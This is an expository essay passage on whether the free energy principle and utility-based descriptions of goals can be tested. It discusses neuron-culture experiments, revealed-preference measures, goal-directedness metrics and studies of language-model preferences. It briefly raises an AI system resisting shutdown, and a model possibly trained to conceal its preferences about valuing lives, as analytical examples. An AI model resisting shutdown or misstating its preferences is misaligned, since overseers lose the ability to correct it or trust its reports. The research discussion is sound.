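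This also shows that the phrase "minimizes surprise" is ambiguous. An animal that minimized its expected surprisal under the 90% and 10% distribution would never go on land. Its average surprisal would be 0.105, compared with 0.325 for an animal that goes on land 10% of the time. If p is fixed, this strict reading rules out a great deal of behavior. But if p can be chosen afterwards, both probabilities can be set to 50%, and every way of dividing the time then gives the same average surprisal, just as every behavior is optimal under a constant utility function.

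What people expect can also differ from what they want. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) gives the example of people born into poverty, who may think they are very likely to lack basic goods. Friston and his colleagues treat an agent's preferences as probabilities, which seems to imply that these people prefer going without. One can avoid this implication by assuming that evolution has given us a belief that harmful states are improbable, because ancestors who spent much time in them left fewer offspring. But this belief can't be the forecast a poor person would give, so the theory needs separate distributions for what people expect and what they want.

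Gershman accepts that one can always write utilities as the logarithms of probabilities, but he regards it as an empirical question whether the beliefs and preferences people's behavior reveals coincide. The claim that they coincide has some content because experimenters could ask people how likely various outcomes are, offer them choices between the same outcomes, and see whether the forecasts predict the choices.

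A reader of Wentworth's post asked why people don't sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. The reader suggested that people first predict a world they would like, then change the real one to match. This may be true of people, but someone could explain any creature's behavior the same way by including in the prediction whatever the creature turns out to seek. They could even explain a creature that sat in the dark by saying it had predicted darkness.

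### Assumptions that yield predictions

Friston and his colleagues expect a theory to be falsifiable once researchers commit to a generative model. Gershman found that researchers have to commit to more than that, and he separated their assumptions to decide which were responsible for a success or failure, which is another instance of the Duhem problem.

If the guess q is unrestricted, free energy is lowest when q equals the posterior, so minimizing it is the same as following Bayes' rule exactly. A theory that the brain follows Bayes' rule, without reference to free energy, makes the same predictions. Both predict little until someone specifies what the brain assumes about the world.

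The best-known predictions that people associate with the principle come from predictive coding. On this theory, feedback connections in the brain carry predictions about the input, and feedforward connections carry the errors in those predictions. To derive it, Friston and his colleagues assumed that:

- the brain's model has levels, with causes at each level producing the ones below;
- the guess q treats the causes as independent of each other, so that a guess about somebody's height and weight, for example, leaves out that tall people tend to be heavier;
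- each part of q has the shape of a bell curve;
- a simpler, quadratic formula can stand in for the free energy near the best guess; and
- the brain lowers this approximate free energy by gradient descent, which means taking small steps downhill.

Gershman thinks experiments support predictive coding well. However, other researchers have built versions of the free energy principle without predictive coding, so they could keep the principle even if predictive coding turned out to be false. That makes it unfair to count predictive coding's successes as evidence for the principle.

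When an animal can act, Friston's theory is that it chooses actions by their expected free energy. This part of the theory is called active inference. If the animal's guesses are exact, Gershman shows that

expected free energy = entropy of the future observations − information gain.

Entropy is average surprisal, so the formula favors actions that teach the animal a lot and have predictable results. Suppose two buttons are equally informative, but one has a more variable outcome. An animal that cares only about information would have no preference, whereas active inference predicts that an animal will press the button with the more predictable outcome.

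*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports a complaint that active inference's predictions are too similar to those of other theories to count as falsifiable. As with Darwinism and its rivals, shared predictions can still turn out false, but their success gives no reason to prefer active inference. To be supported over a rival, active inference has to predict correctly in cases like the two buttons, where the rival predicts something else.

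### Neurons that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to test active inference on living neurons. The researchers grew human and mouse brain cells on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position. Activity in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

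When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular burst of stimulation. When it missed, they received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball, even with no other reward.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15 in 399 sessions. Both human and mouse cultures significantly lengthened their rallies. None of the controls improved, whether the paddle was moved by an array without cells, by cells that got no information about the ball, or by random noise from a computer. The human cells started out worse than the controls. The cultures seemed to have to relearn the game in each session.

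In another 486 sessions, the researchers varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures received the unpredictable stimulation as before. For others, all stimulation stopped for the same length of time before the ball restarted. The rest got no feedback; the ball bounced back and play continued. Only the cultures that received unpredictable stimulation improved over time. Those that got silence did better than those that got no feedback, but by a smaller margin than the cultures that received unpredictable stimulation.

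Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the cells' firing as a stand-in for average surprise. As they had predicted, it rose after unpredictable stimulation, but, awkwardly, it rose even higher after silence, which produced less learning. They suggested that entropy inside the culture need not match the unpredictability of its input, and they called their results supportive but "not conclusive". Their explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the data. In Lakatos's terms, it counts as progress only if it leads to a new prediction, for example about which other signals will produce learning.

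The experiment tested the added claim that neurons change their activity to avoid unpredictable input. It could not test the principle itself, because a culture that never learned would also have tended to return to its common states. The result also has another possible explanation. The feedback after hits and misses differed in frequency and duration as well as predictability, and Kagan and colleagues mention that rapid stimulation is known to strengthen connections between neurons. A cleaner experiment would use pulses of the same strength, number and total duration after hits and misses, and vary only whether their timing was predictable.

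*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a 2025 follow-up, compares the cultures with deep reinforcement learning, which trains artificial networks by reward. The comparison can show how quickly the neurons learn, but fast learning doesn't imply that they are minimizing free energy.

### Predicting how a culture will learn

Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, tested whether the responses of cultured neurons were consistent with minimizing free energy. Such consistency is weak evidence when the framework can describe anything. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, acknowledged this and took on the harder task of predicting responses they had not used to fit their model.

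The researchers stimulated cultured neurons from rat embryos through 32 electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. At each step, each of the first 16 electrodes copied source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25% probability. The other 16 used the reverse probabilities. Telling the sources apart is like picking out two voices at a noisy party. Each culture received 100 sessions with 256 seconds of stimulation each, and many neurons came to respond mainly to one source.

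Isomura and colleagues modeled each culture as a simple network and wrote down a quantity that the network's activity reduces. They had shown earlier that this quantity has the same form as the free energy of a particular generative model. They then added the assumption that the connections between neurons change in a way that reduces the same quantity. After fitting the model to the first 10 sessions, they predicted the other 90 without using any more data.

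Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the responses in the last session. The 4% is less impressive than it sounds because it compares squared quantities, so the predicted strengths could still be off by up to a fifth of their overall size. The researchers also had to estimate the "observed" strengths by fitting the same kind of network to the recordings. The response predictions are better evidence because electrodes recorded the responses directly.

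Isomura and colleagues also used drugs to test the model. In the model, a network with a prior probability of 80% or 20% that a source is on learns poorly when the true figure is 50%. They identified this prior with the neurons' excitability, or how easily they fire. As the model predicts, learning was worse both when they raised excitability with bicuculline and when they lowered it with diazepam.

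These predictions could have failed, and a failure would have counted against the network model or the assumption that activity and connections reduce a shared cost function. But one can state that assumption without mentioning free energy. The principle's contribution was to help researchers choose which learning rule to try. Isomura and colleagues argue that simpler rules can't separate the sources, so this help was useful. If somebody found an equally accurate rule without using the principle, the experiment would no longer be a reason to prefer the principle.

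### Are the neurons really making inferences?

Accurate predictions do not establish that dissociated neuronal cultures perform Bayesian inference, although the 2025 review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls the work of Isomura and colleagues the most direct evidence yet that they do. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out that surprisal can equal the lowest possible free energy even if no physical system performs Bayesian inference. In the example of the rustling grass, the two are equal once someone writes down the right q, whatever happens in the animal's brain.

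Andrews and other critics warn against confusing the map with the territory. Describing a system as if it made inferences may be useful, but it does not show that the system makes them. Ramstead and colleagues deny that the principle involves this mistake. They call the principle a map of the part of the territory that itself behaves like a map. The internal states of a system that responds to its environment come to reflect the conditions outside, so one can read those states as estimates. They argue that such estimation is, by mathematical definition, a form of Bayesian inference.

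This rebuttal works only because it makes "inference" mean very little. By that meaning, a stone makes an inference about the weather because its temperature reflects the temperature of the air. Ramstead and colleagues accept that one thing holds a model of another only in a "very trivial" sense. Someone would still be making the mistake if they proved that a system has beliefs in this sense and then concluded that it can plan, or that it would act on those beliefs in a new situation.

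### Can the principle be true of only some things?

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy defends the free energy principle's ambition by comparing it with evolution. He argues that if biologists found that evolution could not explain why most spiders have eight eyes, people would begin to doubt its explanations of other traits too, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if something else also produced adaptations. Hohwy thinks both theories are so fundamental that they must be true of all life or fail altogether, so he does not consider the principle's claim to cover everything an objection to it. He admits that the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for evolution.

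Hohwy's comparison is helpful, but it concerns a claim that evidence could refute. He asks, for instance, whether some areas of the brain, perhaps beneath the cortex, are better described in terms other than prediction errors. Finding such an area would count against the theory that the whole brain works by reducing prediction errors, but not against the near-tautology about systems with boundaries. Similarly, no spider could refute the statement that organisms with a greater propensity to leave offspring will probably leave more.

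Predictive processing is the wider family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its input. Marcin Miłkowski and Piotr Litwin treat it as a research tradition that contains theories, looser frameworks and modeling tools. They argue that even its more specific versions, which assume a hierarchy of predictions, are flexible enough to explain phenomena that don't exist. Researchers therefore have to add auxiliary models before they can test anything. On this view, one can ask whether the tradition's models are improving, but it makes little sense to ask whether predictive processing as a whole is true.

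### Whether alignment researchers need the principle

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and the brain, argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that researchers can do without the principle, because anything that follows from it also follows from the premises used to prove it. He accepts that some tautologies are worth knowing, such as Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in the laws of physics to conserved quantities. A physicist who tries to avoid that theorem ends up proving it again. But Byrnes says that every claim he has seen about how the brain works is easier to explain without free energy. He agrees, for example, that the cortex predicts its input and learns from its errors, but people had that idea long before the principle.

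Byrnes's best example is a thermostat. In the language of active inference, a thermostat "predicts" that the room will stay at a certain temperature and makes the prediction come true. Suppose two thermostats in one room control the same heater, one set to 20 °C and the other to 22 °C. The heater comes on below 20 °C if both thermostats must call for heat, and below 22 °C if either is enough. This takes seconds to work out if you think of the thermostats as switches, but it is much harder to work out from what they "predict".

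He also complains that this language hides important differences. A weather forecasting computer makes predictions in the ordinary sense, and a thermostat does not. Correcting a belief and choosing an action are also different learning problems, because the senses show what the right prediction would have been, but nothing shows what the best action would have been.

Hamiltonian mechanics reformulates Newton's mechanics in terms of positions, momenta and energy. It is nearly a tautology, applies to atoms and stars alike, and makes many simple problems look harder, so one reply to Byrnes is that his objections would condemn it too. But it passes the test that Byrnes set with Noether's theorem, since physicists can hardly do quantum mechanics without it. They also don't say that stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics, which leaves that open. People do say that animals learn models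 of their surroundings to minimize free energy, yet an organism in perfectly unchanging surroundings might learn nothing, and the principle would still apply to it.

Beren Millidge, who has published on the free energy principle, invented a "Principle of Prime Action" to show that irrefutable principles can differ in value. It says that the action along every path is a prime number. No throw of a ball can refute it, because the Lagrangian can always be multiplied by a number that makes the action prime. If the action comes out as 2.6, multiplying by 5/2.6 makes it 5. But if the next throw has an action of 3.9, the same multiplier gives 7.5, so a new one is needed. These multipliers don't change the predicted path, so requiring the action to be prime adds nothing to the prediction. The principle of least action, by contrast, uses one simple Lagrangian for every throw. By the same standard,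 it is a good sign that Isomura and colleagues kept their generative model unchanged for 90 sessions, whereas writing a new generative model for each new behavior would be like choosing a new multiplier for each throw.

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Roman Leventov argues that generality is an advantage for alignment. Nobody knew what design the first human-level general AI systems would have, or how they might later change themselves, so he wanted a vocabulary that would apply to any design. In that vocabulary, a goal is a belief about the future. He accepts that control theory suits thermostats, but doubts that it suits brains or neural networks, which grow or learn instead of being built to a plan. He also thinks the Pong experiment is hard to make sense of without active inference.

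Leventov concedes more than most defenders do. He finds the step from the free energy principle to active inference unconvincing, and treats active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it. If he is right, evidence for active inference is not evidence for the principle. He also prefers active inference to reinforcement learning because it includes reinforcement learning as a special case. This generality is a good reason to use active inference as a vocabulary, but it also means active inference rules out less than reinforcement learning does.

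Describing goals as beliefs causes a problem in alignment, where the question is often whether a system expects something or wants it. An AI system that forecasts a hurricane expects the hurricane but doesn't have it as a goal. If goals are a special kind of belief, researchers need a way to identify them before the system acts on them. Otherwise they can say that a system "expected" to keep running if it resists being switched off, or "expected" to stop if it doesn't resist, but they can't tell beforehand which kind of system they have built.

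## How to measure how much a framework rules out

Economists measure how much a theory rules out by calculating how often it would fit randomly generated data. Its successes on real data don't show this, because a theory that allows everything would fit any data.

### The share of possible behavior that a theory allows

Suppose the buyer of apples and pears spends the $10 at random each day, with every point on the budget line equally likely. The buyer's choices contradict a stable taste for more fruit only if they include more than 3⅓ apples on Monday, when apples are expensive, and more than 3⅓ pears on Tuesday, when pears are expensive. Each has a one in three chance, so both happen one time in nine. Even with a fixed utility function that favors more fruit, utility maximization allows about 89% of the pairs of choices this buyer could make.

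Stephen Bronars introduced this benchmark of random choice in 1987, and it was still the most popular one when Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, surveyed the field. Reinhard Selten then proposed a score that subtracts the allowed share from the success rate:

score = r − a,

where r is the share of real subjects that the theory fits and a is the share of possible data that it allows. A theory that fits 95% of subjects but allows 90% of possible data scores 0.05. One that fits 70% and allows 20% scores 0.50, although it fails for six times as many people. A negative score means that random data fit the theory better than real people do.

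In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) applied the score to household spending data, which came from a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers, according to their 2010 working paper. They found that accounting for how easy the test is to pass can radically change how well the theory seems to do.

Some theories can only get low scores. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) tests a model in which people overlook some of their options, and 96% of simulated subjects who chose at random passed the test. Even if every real person passed, the model would score only 0.04.

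Utility maximization rules out even less when there are more goods. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) give an example in which it allows 82% of possible choices between two goods and 95% after they add a third. They prove that, for a fixed number of shopping trips and under mild conditions on prices, the allowed share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. To violate utility maximization, buyers have to spend heavily on goods that are comparatively expensive that day. Buyers who choose at random often do this when there are two goods, but when there are hundreds they nearly always spread their spending fairly evenly.

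Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) object in *Are consumers rational?* that the random benchmark may look nothing like actual spending, since real shoppers don't spread their money evenly over hundreds of goods. They prefer to shuffle a consumer's own choices among the budgets the consumer faced. If the real order is no more consistent than the shuffled ones, the consumer might as well have chosen at random. The benchmark can greatly affect the result. When *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) built random data from people's own choices about risk, 95.4% of the data sets failed the test, compared with 7.9% of those built from GPT's choices.

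Selten's score also counts a near miss as a complete failure. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, instead measure how closely a theory can fit hypothetical data sets, which they draw at random after excluding absurd ones, such as those in which people prefer less money. A theory that fits nearly all of them well is not restrictive. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) adapts this into a fraction:

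restrictiveness = theory's average error / largest average error any theory could have.

If a theory misses the hypothetical data by 2 points on average and the worst possible theory misses by 10, the first theory's restrictiveness is 0.2. A framework that can fit everything has a restrictiveness of zero.

### How short a description the theory allows

Suppose somebody chooses between left and right 100 times. A plain list of the choices takes 100 bits. Now suppose that a rule which takes 20 bits to write down gets all but five of them right. The five exceptions could fall in 75,287,520 different places, so the rule and its exceptions take

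20 + log₂ 75,287,520 ≈ 20 + 26 = 46 bits.

Stating the number of exceptions would take a few more bits. Only about a million rules can be written in 20 bits, and the chance that any of them would fit 100 coin tosses this well is less than one in a million billion, so the rule almost certainly reflects a real pattern. With 27 exceptions, the total would exceed 100 bits and the plain list would be shorter.

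Shah's utility function for a robot that twitches at random does not shorten the description of the robot's behavior. Specifying the reward for each of the 100 movements already takes 100 bits, and the description must also state that the robot maximizes the function.

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, uses a version of this idea that charges a theory for its flexibility directly. In bits, the charge is

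complexity = log₂ Σ P_best(x),

where the sum covers every data set x that the experiment could have produced, and P_best(x) is the highest probability that the theory can give x once its adjustable numbers suit x as well as possible. Four choices between left and right can turn out in 16 ways. If a theory can match any of them exactly, each has a best probability of 1 and the complexity is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which is as long as the list. If it can match only two, the complexity is 1 bit.

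Researchers often count a theory's adjustable numbers instead, which can badly misjudge its flexibility. Cueva compares a version of expected utility theory with a rival that distorts probabilities but not the value of money. Each has two adjustable numbers, but in expected utility theory both bend the same curve, so their effects largely overlap. In the rival, one sets the shape of the distortion and the other its height. On 50 simulated gambles, the complexity was 1.88 for expected utility theory and 5.12 for the rival (in natural logarithms). When expected utility theory had generated the data, the usual criteria based on counting adjustable numbers identified it only 48% of the time, no better than chance, while description length identified it 99% of the time.

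But the length of a description depends on the language it's written in. Someone could invent a language that describes their favorite theory in a single bit. The comparison is fair only if researchers choose the language before they see which theory it favors.

### Predicting choices that the theory has not seen

A more direct test is to fit a utility function to some behavior and use it to predict the rest. Boccardi (2015), in *Performance Analysis of Axiomatic Models*, judges utility maximization by how precisely it predicts choices from budgets a consumer has not yet faced.

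How much the assumption of a stable taste for more fruit rules out depends on what the buyer has already bought. If the buyer gets 4 apples and 2 pears on Monday, the assumption implies that they will get more than 3⅓ apples on Tuesday, which rules out a third of Tuesday's budget line. If the buyer gets 2 apples and 6 pears on Monday, the assumption rules out nothing on Tuesday, because Monday's bundle would then cost $14, which is more than the buyer has to spend.

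A specific utility function predicts much more. Anyone who keeps Monday's function, U = x⁴y, for Tuesday must predict 8 apples and 1 pear. The original buyer got 2 apples and 4 pears, so that prediction is wrong.

Holding back some of the data is not a complete safeguard. In Cueva's simulations, fitting both theories to part of the data and testing them on the rest still identified expected utility theory only 68% of the time. The held-back gambles were of the same kind as the others, so the more flexible rival could match expected utility theory's predictions on both. New circumstances are usually a harder test, especially when the two theories make different predictions about them.

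### Comparing a goal with a rival description

A description in terms of goals may predict well and still be unnecessary. A falling stone reaches the ground reliably, but gravity predicts this without giving the stone a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore compare two descriptions of the same system. A "device" description specifies which output follows each input, and an "agent" description specifies what the system optimizes. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

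P(agent | behavior) / P(device | behavior) = [P(behavior | agent) / P(behavior | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)].

Suppose an object on a grid makes ten moves towards a lamp. Each move has a probability of 0.9 if the object is an agent seeking the lamp, and 0.25 if it is a device equally likely to move in any of four directions. The behavior then favors the agent by (0.9/0.25)¹⁰, or about 366,000 to 1. But if the lamp is due north, a device that nearly always moves north predicts the moves just as well, and the ratio falls to 1. If the lamp were then moved, the two descriptions would predict different behavior. Calculating P(behavior | agent) also requires averaging over all the goals the agent might have had, so a goal invented to match 100 random twitches adds very little to that probability.

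*Measuring Goal-Directedness* takes a related approach. Given a utility function U, it considers every average utility that a system could achieve and, for each, finds the most random policy that achieves it. These are the maximum entropy policies. They assume nothing about the system except how well it does by U. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better the best of them predicts the system's actions than a uniform guess does:

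MEG(π) = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(a | h) − log 1/n ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, q ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U, and n is the number of available actions. The sum covers each action a and the history h before it, and E is the average over what the system does under π.

For example, let food appear on a robot's left or right at random, and let U be 1 if the robot turns towards it and 0 otherwise. If the robot does so 90% of the time, the best q does too, and the robot's goal-directedness in bits is

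0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53.

A robot that always turns towards the food scores 1 bit. A robot with a jammed wheel that always turns right scores 0, because only half its turns are towards the food. But if U may depend on the turn itself, the jammed robot scores a full bit for having the goal of turning right. It gets this score even though the jammed wheel explains the turns just as well, because the measure compares goals only with random guessing.

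Under this definition, a robot that turns away from the food 90% of the time scores 0.53. The maximum entropy policies for U include those that perform badly on U, and they are the same as the policies for −U. The score shows that the food affects the robot's behavior, but not whether the robot seeks or avoids it.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes this definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The observer does have to choose what U may depend on, but anyone can then check the score and test whether the same U predicts the robot's next hundred turns.

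### Why behavior does not reveal preferences by itself

Telling R from −R is a much more serious problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns what people want by watching them. Because people make mistakes, the system has to work out a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, at the same time as a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior, biases included. Together they produce the person's policy, p(R) = π.

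Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that very different pairs produce the same policy. Suppose somebody eats chocolate after every dinner. They may like chocolate and choose well. They may hate it and always choose what they like least. Or they may want nothing at all and eat it out of habit. In symbols, the pairs are

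(p, R), (−p, −R) and (p_π, 0),

where −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, and p_π always produces the policy π whatever the reward. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest pair doesn't reliably pick out the true one either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The pair with no reward is close to the simplest possible, since it contains little beyond the policy itself. A perfectly rational planner paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, which is Shah's utility function again, is also close to the simplest. The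 true pair is probably more complicated than either of these, because it has to separate the person's wants from their mistakes. For example, it has to include the fact that irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for something, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This hardly matters for predicting the person, since all these pairs imply the same behavior, but it matters a great deal for helping them. Under one pair, an assistant should buy more chocolate, and under another it should throw the chocolate away. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the assistant does, some reward function compatible with the person's behavior makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

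Observers can break the tie only by assuming something about how people choose. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose option a with probability

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b)),

where the sum covers all the options b. Reversing the signs of both β and R changes nothing, so the formula alone can't distinguish liking from hating. Assuming that β is positive does, because people are then more likely to choose what they like. Somebody who eats chocolate nine times out of ten must like it, by a margin of (ln 9)/β over going without. To find the size of the margin, one also has to fix β.

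This assumption works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who keeps smoking while wishing to stop will look as if they want to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more flexible method, which starts from noisy rationality and then learns the person's systematic errors, partly by learning the planner from cases where the reward is already known. For instance, if a person plays a game for money and clearly wants to win, their moves show how they plan, and we can use that planner to infer what they want elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of them already, since they often agree about each other's wants and mistakes.

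### What may set a free parameter

Researchers have to set a free parameter using something other than the data it is supposed to explain. The planner in the money game meets this rule. Researchers can easily break it with surprisal theory, the account of reading difficulty that fits any data if they may pick any language model. Cotterell argues that they need independent grounds for which family of language models they consider and for how they pick one model from it.

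John Hale, who proposed the theory in 2001, had such grounds for the first choice. He considered only models built from grammatical rules because he thought the human mind uses such rules when it reads. Later researchers switched to whatever neural network was popular, mostly without arguing that it resembles a reader.

The theory then had difficulty explaining sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which mislead readers until the last word. Language models greatly underestimated how much these sentences slow people down. In 2026 Ryo Yoshida and colleagues trained models on the reading times themselves, and the models then reproduced the slowdown. Cotterell compares this to the search for Vulcan, but the comparison is unfair to Le Verrier, because the planet he proposed should have been visible through a telescope. The retrained models are better tested on something new,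 and there they still failed to reproduce a well-known difference in difficulty between two kinds of relative clause.

Michael Hahn and colleagues had already done better in 2022. They assumed that readers forget some earlier words, and worked out which words a reader with limited memory should keep to predict the next ones. They did not fit this model to reading times, yet it made detailed predictions about sentences with nested clauses, and three experiments confirmed them. Cotterell considers this only a partial success, because the underlying language model, GPT-2, was not justified in the same way.

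Supporters of the theory could reply that readers predict as well as their limited minds allow, which would explain why the best language models no longer match them. Cotterell welcomes this reply if supporters specify the limits and find evidence for them outside the reading data. If they can add a new limit whenever a prediction fails, the limits become a free parameter and the theory can again fit any result.

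## Testing claims about AI goals: the added assumptions and the results

Researchers can test claims about AI goals only after they add assumptions to the bare statement that a system maximizes utility. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, suit these tests because experimenters can put the same question to one model thousands of times, and can compare copies saved at different stages of its training. Experimenters have tested four such assumptions:

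- A model keeps the same preferences when the wording or the context changes.
- Its choices from different budgets pass revealed-preference tests.
- More capable models are more coherent.
- Training gives a model a particular goal, such as pleasing the grader that scores its answers.

A system could maximize some utility function and still fail all four. A model that changes its answer whenever two options swap places still maximizes a function that scores options by their position on the page.

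### Whether preferences survive a change of wording

The assumption of stable preferences is that a model's utility function depends only on the options themselves, not on their order, the answer scale or any other detail that leaves the options unchanged. Answers that change with such details count against the assumption.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of them to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked in both orders, several times, and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers x to y. They then fitted the formula

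P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula could easily have failed, because it has only 1,000 adjustable numbers and the 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues fitted it to some of a model's answers and used it to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, less than 1% of the triples of outcomes were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

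The utilities also passed tests that go beyond ranking. In larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. This held even when the models had to supply the probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of individual Democratic candidates winning. Mazeika and colleagues also wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two starting points led to a good or a bad ending with some probability. In larger models, the utility of a starting point depended more on where it was likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models seem to have relied on information about real-world causes.

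Stated preferences are a weaker guide to what a model does when it answers freely. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether it named the painting it had given the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. That is far better than picking at random from a long list, but the utilities still don't explain many of the choices.

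Mazeika and colleagues could also partly predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. This bears on Hodgson's distinction between a function that merely describes choices and one that exists inside the chooser. It doesn't settle which kind these utilities are, because a model might represent how good an outcome is without using that information to choose. To find out, researchers would have to alter the representation and see whether the choices change.

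Asking every question in both orders and averaging the answers can make unstable answers look like indifference. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time, so the formula treats it as indifferent, although its answers depended only on position. This effect can't explain the main result, because larger models had stronger preferences even after the averaging.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys and deliberately varied the format. They changed whether the possible answers ran from strongest to weakest or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries surveyed, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

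They also asked the models to judge 600 pairs of job application letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural dimensions. So did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. A manager and an applicant might reasonably look for different things in a letter, though Khan and colleagues consider the roles interchangeable for this purpose. Reversing the list of answers is a cleaner test because it gives nobody a reason to change their opinion.

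The two teams disagree most directly about how GPT-4o values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favored some over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time. They concluded that the question format had largely created the preferences.

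That conclusion goes a little too far. If GPT-4o had broken ties at random, its forced choices should not have favored particular countries. Mazeika and colleagues had also noted that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and developers have good reasons to train it to do so. The neutral answers may therefore reflect what the model has learned to say about a sensitive subject.

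But the figure of ten to one is also less solid than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of N lives in a country follows the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b.

If two countries have the same a, their exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. If b differs by 0.23 and a is 1, then 1.26 lives in one country are worth one life in the other. If a is 0.1, the rate is ten to one. A slight preference for one country therefore produces a large exchange rate when the model's choices depend little on the number of lives.

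One could distinguish these explanations by offering the model a choice between 10 lives in one country and 11 in another, with a neutral answer available. A model that values all lives equally should choose the 11. If it stays neutral, it either can't compare the two or has learned to avoid the question. Similarly, slightly improving one option can reveal a gap in someone's preferences between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album.

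So far, the assumption holds fairly well when researchers ask in the same way each time, but poorly when they change how they ask. Both teams tested models that are now well behind the best ones, so current models may be either more or less stable.

### Revealed preferences with a budget

The revealed-preference test assumes that a model's choices come from a stable utility function that increases with the amount of each good. Choices like those of the buyer of apples and pears would be evidence against this assumption.

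In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, economists had a GPT model divide budgets at many prices. The decisions concerned risky investments, payments now or later, sharing with another person, and food. The model's choices were more consistent than those of human subjects, but they became less consistent when the economists described the prices differently.

However, a program can pass the test without comparing options. Suppose it always spends half its budget on each of two goods. Anyone who maximizes U = xy, where x and y are the quantities of the goods, would do the same at any prices, so the program passes perfectly even though it never compares the prices. Saying that it splits its budget in half is shorter than describing it in terms of goals, and predicts its choices just as well.

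Mazeika and colleagues also complained that such experiments cover only a few budget problems. Their own 500 outcomes are far more varied, but their models only gave opinions about them and never had to spend anything. A better experiment would combine variety with spending by giving a model a limited budget of time or money during real work, with prices that change enough to make inconsistent choices likely.

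Developers could also train models to pass the test. *GARP-EFM* (2026) proposes using the structure of revealed preference to improve foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. GARP is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, the condition that Afriat's test checks. If a developer trains a model to satisfy this condition, the model's later success on similar tasks shows that the training worked. It is not evidence that capable systems become utility maximizers by themselves, because the developer used the condition to build the system. By Worrall's standard, only consistency in an area that the training left out could support that claim.

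### Whether more capable models are more coherent

Coherence arguments lead people to expect that AI systems will behave more like utility maximizers as they become more capable. The decline in circular preferences in larger models fits this expectation. But people who worry about a capable system with the wrong goal usually imagine it pursuing that goal consistently, so its mistakes should point in the same direction. If mistakes stay scattered as models improve, that would count against this version of the claim.

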